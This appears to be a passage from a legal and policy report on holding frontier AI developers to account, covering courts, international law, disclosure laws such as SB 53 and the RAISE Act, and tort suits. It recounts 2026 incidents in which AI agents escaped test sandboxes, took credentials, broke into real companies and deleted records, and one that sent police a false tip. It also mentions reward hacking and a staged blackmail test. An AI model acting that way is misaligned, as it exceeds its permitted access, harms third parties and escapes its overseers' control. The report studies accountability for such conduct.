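# Holding AI Developers to Account Through Public Scrutiny and International Courts

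## What a legal claim against an AI developer requires

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit. All five are American, but people almost everywhere use their systems or suffer harm from them. A company is legally accountable if someone can make it explain its conduct and can impose a consequence for it. Courts, regulators, prosecutors and international bodies all have some power to do this, but only over certain defendants and at the request of certain complainants.

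Exposing conduct is usually easier than imposing a consequence for it. A journalist, a researcher or the company itself can publish what happened, which may cause embarrassment but doesn't force anyone to pay or stop anything. For example, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how OpenAI published six episodes in which its models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet or passed messages between training environments meant to be separate. OpenAI also gave itself six business days to report a future case that is ready to disclose, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases that involve third parties. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told the reporters that the industry had no common disclosure standard and that the company was acting voluntarily. Missing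 a deadline would look bad, but the procedure sets no penalty for it. A regulator might try to penalize the broken promise under consumer law, as a deceptive business practice.

### The five requirements

To obtain a binding outcome, a complainant needs a forum with jurisdiction, standing to bring the claim, a legal duty that binds the defendant, evidence of breach and causation, and an enforceable remedy. A claim that lacks any one of these fails. Some bodies are easier to approach (anyone can write to a UN human-rights expert, for example), but they tend to lack the power to issue binding orders.

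Jurisdiction is a court's legal power over a given party and dispute. In the United States, a company must answer almost any kind of claim in the state where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014). Elsewhere, the claimant must connect the dispute itself to the place where the claim is brought, for example by showing that the injury happened there. A California court is therefore the safest choice for establishing jurisdiction over a developer run from California, even if the claimant has never been to the state.

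Standing is the right of a person or group to bring a particular claim. US federal courts require a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and a court order could remedy. A well-founded fear that AI is dangerous does not meet that test by itself. Some other legal systems are less strict. Portugal's constitution, for example, lets citizens and associations sue to defend certain public interests, such as public health.

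The developer's legal duty must come from a contract, a statute, or the general law of negligence, which requires reasonable care towards people whom one's conduct could foreseeably injure. A cause of action is a rule that entitles a claimant to a remedy once she proves certain facts. Much criticism of AI companies identifies no cause of action, because a developer can fall well short of its published principles without breaking any rule that a stranger in another country could invoke against it.

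The claimant must then prove her case, which in an ordinary American civil case means showing that her account is more likely true than not. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The company that built an AI system holds most of the evidence about it, such as prompts, network logs and the model's recorded reasoning. Discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant documents and testimony, is a strong tool for getting this material in American courts. Courts in continental Europe generally give claimants much less access to the other side's evidence.

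A claimant who wins must still enforce the judgment. A court can award damages, declare that someone broke the law, or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. But it can enforce its decision only where it can reach the defendant or its assets. Suppose a Portuguese court awards damages against a company whose money is in California. The claimant must then ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment. California has a statute for this, with a list of exceptions, but it covers only money judgments other than fines and penalties. A claimant would need another legal basis to enforce a foreign order to stop training a model there.

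### Why international law reaches states more easily than companies

States have written treaties mostly to bind one another. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, applies these rules to AI agents, meaning systems that take actions on computers with little human supervision. A state may not use agents to undermine another state's sovereignty or interfere coercively in its affairs. Human-rights treaties also require states to refrain from violations and to protect people from harm by others, including companies. States "arguably" also have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take care that agents developed or deployed on their territory do not harm other states, or companies and individuals abroad, through malfunction or misuse. The word "arguably" is fair because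 some governments accept due diligence in cyberspace only as a voluntary norm.

Companies have no matching set of duties. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, they should look for and prevent harm to human rights, but according to the same Just Security article, such commitments are voluntary and cannot be enforced internationally. This is mostly because states have rarely chosen to impose duties on companies by treaty. They could do so, since investment treaties already give companies rights that they regularly use to sue governments.

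A company's act does not ordinarily count as an act of its home state, the country where it is incorporated or run from. A state is responsible for private conduct only in limited circumstances, chiefly where it directed or controlled that conduct. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computer systems, the injured state would have to claim that the United States failed to take reasonable steps beforehand, and a state is usually responsible for such a failure only if the harm was foreseeable. Even a state that is plainly in breach may face no penalty. An injured state can go to an international court if one has jurisdiction, take countermeasures such as sanctions, or turn to the UN Security Council, where political division often prevents any decision.

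A treaty that binds states can still lead to rules for companies, most directly through legislation. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001), to which both Portugal and the United States are parties, requires each state to make intentional, unauthorised access to a computer system a crime. States must also hold a company liable if one of its leading figures commits such an offence for its benefit, or supervises so poorly that a subordinate can. Portugal's cybercrime law of 2009 turns these obligations into offences that a Portuguese prosecutor can charge, so it places duties on AI developers that the convention itself does not. The offences fit AI agents poorly, though, because the drafters had in mind a human offender who meant to break in.

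Judges can achieve a similar result without new legislation by reading treaty rights into an open-ended standard of national law. In November 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague held that the oil company Shell owes a duty of care under Dutch law to limit its emissions. The court used human-rights treaties to interpret that duty, although the treaties do not bind Shell directly. It declined to order any particular percentage cut. Both methods depend on some state's institutions being willing to act. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) expected most AI norms to rely on states for enforcement, although industry standards may shape practice and treaties may limit it.

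The main institutions differ a good deal in whom they will hear and whom they can call to answer.

| Institution | Who may complain | Who may be the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| National civil court | Anyone with standing, including foreigners and companies | Companies and individuals; states, within the limits of immunity |
| National criminal court | Usually a public prosecutor | Individuals; in many countries also companies |
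| Data-protection authority in the EU | A person whose data is at issue, or a non-profit acting for that person | Companies and public bodies that handle personal data |
| European Court of Human Rights | Individuals, groups and NGOs claiming to be victims; member states | Member states |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Individuals claiming to be victims | States that have accepted its complaints procedure |
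| International Court of Justice | States | States |
| International Criminal Court | Its prosecutor, acting alone or on a referral from a member state or the UN Security Council | Individuals |
| OECD national contact point | Any interested party, such as a union or NGO | Multinational companies |
| UN human-rights experts | Anyone with credible information | States and companies |

Of the international bodies listed, only the OECD contact points and the UN experts take complaints against a company, and neither can issue a binding order.

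### The agent incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four frontier developers admitted that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Most of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden text.

OpenAI's case came out first. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion by an AI agent, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. The models had been working on very difficult hacking problems in an environment meant to have no open internet access, with their usual safeguards reduced. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the problems and broke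 in to get them. A week later OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The company admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission. In early July heavy agent activity crashed the package server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests, and by 8 July agents were online again. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July. OpenAI said the leaders who handled the July crash had not understood the significance of what the agents were doing. Late May is probably the most useful date in the document for a claimant in negligence, because a developer whose staff have already seen one agent escape will struggle to call the next escape unforeseeable.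 The document also helps the defence, at least against a criminal charge, because it describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, staff began the review on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs, and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. They notified all three on 27 July. The two they managed to reach had noticed nothing, and a victim who does not know of an intrusion cannot sue over it. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, although it did, and Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the incident Anthropic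 judged to have the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to behave as intended. On 9 September it withdrew that reading, described the behaviour as misaligned and reckless, and reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report had mentioned access to data but not deletion. Anthropic published all this voluntarily and gave METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate.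 Even so, a claimant who had relied on the July report would have understated both the damage and the fault, which is the practical case for discovery. Anthropic also applied the word "reckless" to a model, whereas a criminal court would want to know what the people in charge were thinking.

Meta and Google disclosed less. *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Claims Journal, 2026) quoted Meta's statement of 5 August that a model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after a configuration error by Irregular. On 18 September, Google confirmed three break-ins, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). They dated from May, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported them first. Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular said every relevant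 developer had notice in late July, about seven weeks before Google's confirmation. Google said that it had informed the three companies, that they suffered no damage, and that the behaviour was not misalignment, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026).

Irregular's role as a contractor in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases would complicate a lawsuit, because each developer could blame Irregular and Irregular could blame the developer. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but a court might well not read this as an admission of liability, since Anthropic was describing an engineering practice.

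One further incident differs legally because a government ran the test. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted of the Claude model involved. Scientific American reported that the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. If the agents had caused serious harm abroad, the injured state would have needed a much shorter argument than in the company cases, because the acts of a government body are the acts of the state.

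Later sections cover the EU inquiries and the private lawsuits that cite the incidents. In an early step to preserve evidence, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep all documents that might be relevant to the Hugging Face breach, Claims Journal reported.

### An invented case: the Portuguese example

None of the four developers reported that anyone was injured, so the real incidents leave much of the law untested. Later sections apply each legal route to the following hypothetical case.

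A developer run from California is testing an unreleased model on its own premises with the usual safeguards switched off. Staff give an agent a hacking exercise and tell it that it has no internet access. Nobody instructs it to attack a real target. Some weeks earlier, employees had seen another agent get online from the same environment, and the company had patched the gap and continued testing. The agent finds a new way onto the internet, comes across a medical-records firm in Portugal, enters with a password that someone had left exposed, copies patient files and deletes others. Part of the firm's backup is unusable. Hospitals postpone treatment, several patients receive the wrong medication, and some suffer lasting injury. The developer discovers the intrusion in its logs and informs the firm. The firm, the hospitals and the patients lose a total of €40 million.

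The earlier warning comes from OpenAI's account, the exposed password from Google's, and the deleted records from Anthropic's. The injuries and the sum have no counterpart in the real cases.

The possible complainants face different obstacles. The records firm can show a direct financial loss, but the developer will answer that the firm left a password in the open and kept poor backups. The patients have the gravest injuries but also the longest chain of causation, which runs through the firm's backups and the hospitals' decisions. Portugal could bring a complaint before the International Court of Justice only against the United States, and only if it found a basis for the court's jurisdiction.

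## Public scrutiny: what outsiders can learn and when it changes conduct

In the Portuguese example, the records firm hears about the intrusion because the developer checked its own logs and decided to tell the firm. Outsiders learn most of what they know about frontier developers in roughly this way. The company finds something, decides whether to disclose it, and chooses the date and the wording. Disclosure laws in a few American states now limit that choice, and employees, independent testers and journalists sometimes limit it further.

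### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, requires such a developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Materially false or misleading statements about these matters are unlawful unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

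The company decides most of what goes into the framework. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. The duty to follow the framework is probably the stronger part of the law, because it lets the state's attorney general enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary promise.

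Within weeks, an outside group tried to use that duty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own framework (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The Midas Project could not seek a penalty in court itself, because the statute reserves that action for the attorney general. On 30 September the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026).

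SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has come to pass, a term the law limits to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

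State officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). So a law written partly to address loss of control did not require anyone to report the year's best-known loss-of-control incident. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

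In the Portuguese case, the patients' injuries would probably make the incident reportable, although the developer could argue that the hospitals' decisions caused them. If nobody had been hurt, the developer would not have to report the deleted files or the €40 million loss. Even if the developer reported the incident, the patients would not see the report, because California exempts these reports from its public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, aggregated information, once a year from January 2027. The developer would not have to publish a transparency report on the model either, because that duty arises only when it makes a model available to others. The patients could file their own report, but the office would not have to review it.

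New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows a similar plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table compares SB 53 with the amending bill as introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

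| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
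| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general |
| Private right to sue | None for penalties | None, by express provision |
| Public access to incident reports | None | None |
| Whistleblower provisions | A dedicated chapter | None in the act itself |

A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, so a developer would have to commit many violations before the money mattered. New York's more useful innovation may be the office's power to make rules, including requirements for further reporting or publication. The office could use that power to cover incidents that the present definition misses, without waiting for the legislature. But the act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly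 in New York, so it might not cover an unreleased model being tested in California.

Illinois has passed a similar law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and the EU has its own disclosure duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defended the Californian approach, in which companies supply evidence and public bodies check it, as a way to learn while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. It also said that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) raised a broader doubt about whether regulation centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face case more directly supports the narrower criticism, since the government can't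 check evidence it never receives.

### What employees may reveal

Employees can report what a company has left out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bans contracts that would prevent such a report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

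The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices an agent on the open internet may well not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025) described the available relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees.

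Older law fills part of the gap. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who tells a government agency about conduct she reasonably believes to be illegal, and SB 53 leaves it intact. It is less help to someone who has seen a danger that breaks no rule, and many of the concerns inside AI companies are about such dangers. New York's general statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, goes further by protecting employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A successful claimant can recover lost pay. An engineer in New York may therefore have better protection under this general law than a colleague in San Francisco has under SB 53, which was written for AI.

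These provisions protect reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, but they are not a safe basis for going to the press. SB 53 also keeps covered employees' reports out of the public record. The public may therefore hear what a whistleblower told an official only if the official acts.

### What companies publish about themselves

The fullest regular disclosures are system cards, documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) covered safety tests before release, the models' tendency to cheat on tasks ("reward hacking"), the safety of agents that operate computers, and a broad search for signs of misalignment. It included unflattering results, such as Claude Opus 4's attempt to blackmail a fictional engineer in a staged test.

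The developer still selects the tests and writes up the results, and a reader can seldom check either. Timing is another weakness. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, a shorter document of the same kind, some weeks later. SB 53 now requires the main contents to appear by the day of release, and a developer can comply by publishing a system card. However, all of the break-ins of 2026 took place during tests, and some involved models that the public could not yet use, so a document tied to release comes too late for those cases.

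Incident reports are less regular, and a small case in Philadelphia shows how slowly they can arrive. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On the night of 18 July 2026, the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to write that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its report on 9 October. A note in Anthropic's report says the police were told on 8 October, but CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved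 murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also gives 7 October.

The public therefore waited 83 days to learn of the tip, and Anthropic itself did not know for the first 72. The police could not have told anyone sooner because they learned of the tip from Anthropic. They then searched their records and found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A stricter reporting deadline would have done little to shorten that delay. California allows 15 days from discovery, and Anthropic told the police after nine. New York's 72-hour rule would have saved about six days. Neither law would have applied, since nobody was hurt. Only closer monitoring of the model could have removed the ten weeks before Anthropic discovered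 the tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) did not name the police department or any other organisation involved. The company said that names might expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems and that the organisations had asked not to be named. The public knows the police department was Philadelphia's because the department issued a statement. The same report describes a model that ran commands on a university's server and another that queried a state agency's database without paying the fee, but readers cannot find out which university or agency. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving public bodies. It had good reasons to withhold the names, but without them outsiders cannot test the company's view that the actions had "minimal real-world impact".

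The break-ins that Anthropic announced on 30 July had also gone unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic dated the earliest to April, about three months before it began to look.

### What others can find out

Independent researchers can test a released product without access to the company's files, but they need an account, which the developer can close. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' terms of use discourage safety research, and asked developers to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their systems in good faith. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer invites them, usually under an agreement about what they may see and publish.

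The newest version of this arrangement comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Six companies, including the five best-known frontier developers, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor with access to agent logs could find incidents that the company has missed. But the company will hire the auditor, and the public will benefit only if somebody publishes the findings or a regulator can demand them. An auditor whom the company can dismiss may not provide the "independent, credible, third-party verification" that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, called for in response to Anthropic's October report (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

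Journalists don't need an invitation or a legal right to investigate, but they do need a source. Bot Mutiny noted that Google disclosed its three break-ins only after the *Wall Street Journal* had approached it. Reporters can't compel anyone to hand over logs, which is why documents from lawsuits often reveal more than leaked ones.

Securities law compels disclosure for the benefit of investors. Listed companies such as Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, must describe the material risks to their business, and shareholders can sue them for misleading statements. They must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. If Google's agent broke into somebody else's network, the victim would normally be the one required to file, and only if it were a listed company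 that considered the damage material.

In *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, Venturini and Meira (2026) pointed out that no single source brings together information about AI harms along the supply chain. They proposed a permanent international mechanism to document these harms. It would collect evidence from unions, reporters and affected communities and pass it to the UN's human-rights bodies. The mechanism would be most useful for harms that people can see, such as discrimination or a data centre's use of scarce water, because victims of an intrusion they never noticed would have no evidence to submit.

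### Evidence that exposure changes conduct

The best-known study of this question, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), tested an older technology, commercial software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and published the error rates of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii by name. All three companies' programs did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

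| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate, 2017 test | Error rate, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

In 2018, none of the five systems was wrong more than 1% of the time on lighter-skinned men. The companies named in the first audit had all released new versions within months, though no regulator had ordered them to.

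The comparison is suggestive, but it was not an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse start. Five companies is a small sample, and the named ones knew which photographs the researchers would probably use again. Even so, the improvement was so large and so fast that the audit very likely had some effect. The conditions were unusually favourable because the defect was easy to measure, fixing it improved the product, and customers could switch to a competitor.

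General scorecards for AI developers have had less success. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models' data, computing power, risks and use. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers had invited companies to submit information directly, then fell to 41 in December 2025. In that last round, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 (down from 60 the year before) and xAI 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. IBM scored 95, so some companies could clearly disclose more. IBM sells mainly to businesses, whose lawyers tend to ask where the training data came from, and this may explain its score better than fear of public embarrassment does.

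The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers' safety practices. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind's from D+ to C and Meta's from F to D. In December 2025, no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The higher overall grades are weak evidence of safer conduct, because the panel and the criteria changed between editions and a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy.

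The disclosures of 2026 changed what companies did, at least in the short term. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's admission, and after later discoveries, including the Philadelphia tip, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It is hard to credit publicity alone with any of these changes, because state attorneys general were already asking companies to keep documents, and the companies had their own reasons to stop agents from getting onto the internet.

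### Two campaigns against OpenAI

The campaign over OpenAI's exit agreements is a purer case of publicity. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

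No official had ordered OpenAI to drop the clause. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can penalise companies for obstructing reports to it, but news of the complaint emerged only in July, after OpenAI had dropped the clause. The company had a strong private reason to act, because it was competing for a small number of researchers who could read the articles and work elsewhere, and it gave up very little by making the change. SB 53 later made part of the concession binding on every frontier developer by banning contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities.

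Much more money was at stake in OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and from 2019 the charity controlled a subsidiary that could take investors' money. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the charity would give up control. In response, a coalition of non-profit, labour and philanthropic leaders sent Bonta a 29-page petition that accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable obligations and urged him to investigate, according to techyes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*. Former employees and legal scholars sent a separate open letter to Bonta and to Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

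The petitioners wrote to these two officials because American law generally makes attorneys general responsible for protecting charitable assets, and members of the public usually lack standing to sue. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead on conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the new for-profit company. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general also secured advance notice of significant changes to the arrangement.

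Many petitioners had wanted the charity's wealth to go to a fully independent organisation, which did not happen. The foundation received about 26% of the company, and its board overlaps heavily with the company's. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the foundation would ever overrule the business. Still, the conditions go far beyond what OpenAI had offered in December 2024. It is impossible to say how much the petitions contributed, because Elon Musk was suing over the same plan and the attorneys general had begun asking questions before the coalition's petition arrived. But the petitions reached officials who could have gone to court to block the transaction, whereas Piper's articles had not needed to reach anyone with that power.

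Publicity therefore seems to be enough on its own when a company can fix the problem cheaply and depends on people who care about the problem, such as customers or staff who are hard to replace. A demand to delay a profitable model or give up control of a company probably needs an official's backing. The Portuguese patients have little leverage of either kind, because they buy nothing from the developer and the officials closest to it answer to Californian voters.

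### Whether disclosure duties discourage testing

Critics of disclosure laws object that a company that must report what it finds has a reason to look less carefully. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model this effect in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. A firm that can keep bad results quiet has more reason to test, because it can publish only the good ones. If the law makes it publish everything, testing is riskier for the firm, and it may choose not to test. Mandatory disclosure therefore tells consumers more of what the firm knows but may reduce how much the firm learns. In the model, this effect disappears under strict liability, where a firm is responsible for harm even without proof of carelessness, because it gains nothing from ignorance if it must pay for the harm anyway.

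SB 53 is open to this objection because its reporting deadline runs only from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its agents' logs will not miss it. The same concern applies to written records. OpenAI's published account of its early warning signs could help claimants, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next developer not to put such matters in writing.

Some features of the law, however, encourage developers to look for problems and report them. The frameworks must describe how a developer assesses dangerous capabilities, and skipping a promised assessment is a violation. Confidential reporting frustrates the public but also makes candour less risky, as it has in aviation, where pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976. Anthropic's July review shows that a developer will sometimes search for problems without any legal duty, although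 the review started only after a competitor's embarrassment and before anyone knew how admitting such problems might be treated in court.

A better reply is to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. American rules on consumer products already treat a manufacturer as knowing what it would have known had it taken due care, so wilful ignorance is no excuse for failing to report a defect. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such rule, and they set no minimum period for keeping agents' logs. A developer that deleted its logs after a month would break neither law unless its own framework promised to keep them longer. That developer would then have no record of causing an intrusion like the one from January, which Anthropic found months later.

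## Compensation claims by injured people

The disclosure laws in California and New York don't compensate people injured by AI systems. An injured person has to sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that make wrongdoers pay for the harm they cause. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 suits against AI companies before September 2026 over suicides, mass shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Most concerned OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some involve no violence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says the chatbot's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

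| Case | Court and start | Injury | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal court, Florida, October 2024 | A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot | Agreement in principle to settle, January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | State court, California, August 2025 | A 16-year-old died by suicide after discussing methods with ChatGPT | OpenAI denied liability, November 2025 |
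| Florida State University suit | Federal court, Florida, 2026 | A gunman who had allegedly consulted ChatGPT killed the claimant's husband in April 2025 | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, and the widow opposed this |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Federal court, California, from April 2026 | A ChatGPT user killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026 | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, November 2026 |

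Character Technologies is much smaller than the frontier developers, but Megan Garcia, the boy's mother, also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight of them did so in one week of October.

### The duty of care

The main difficulty in the Tumbler Ridge suits is that American law readily holds people responsible for their own careless conduct but much less readily requires them to protect one stranger from another.

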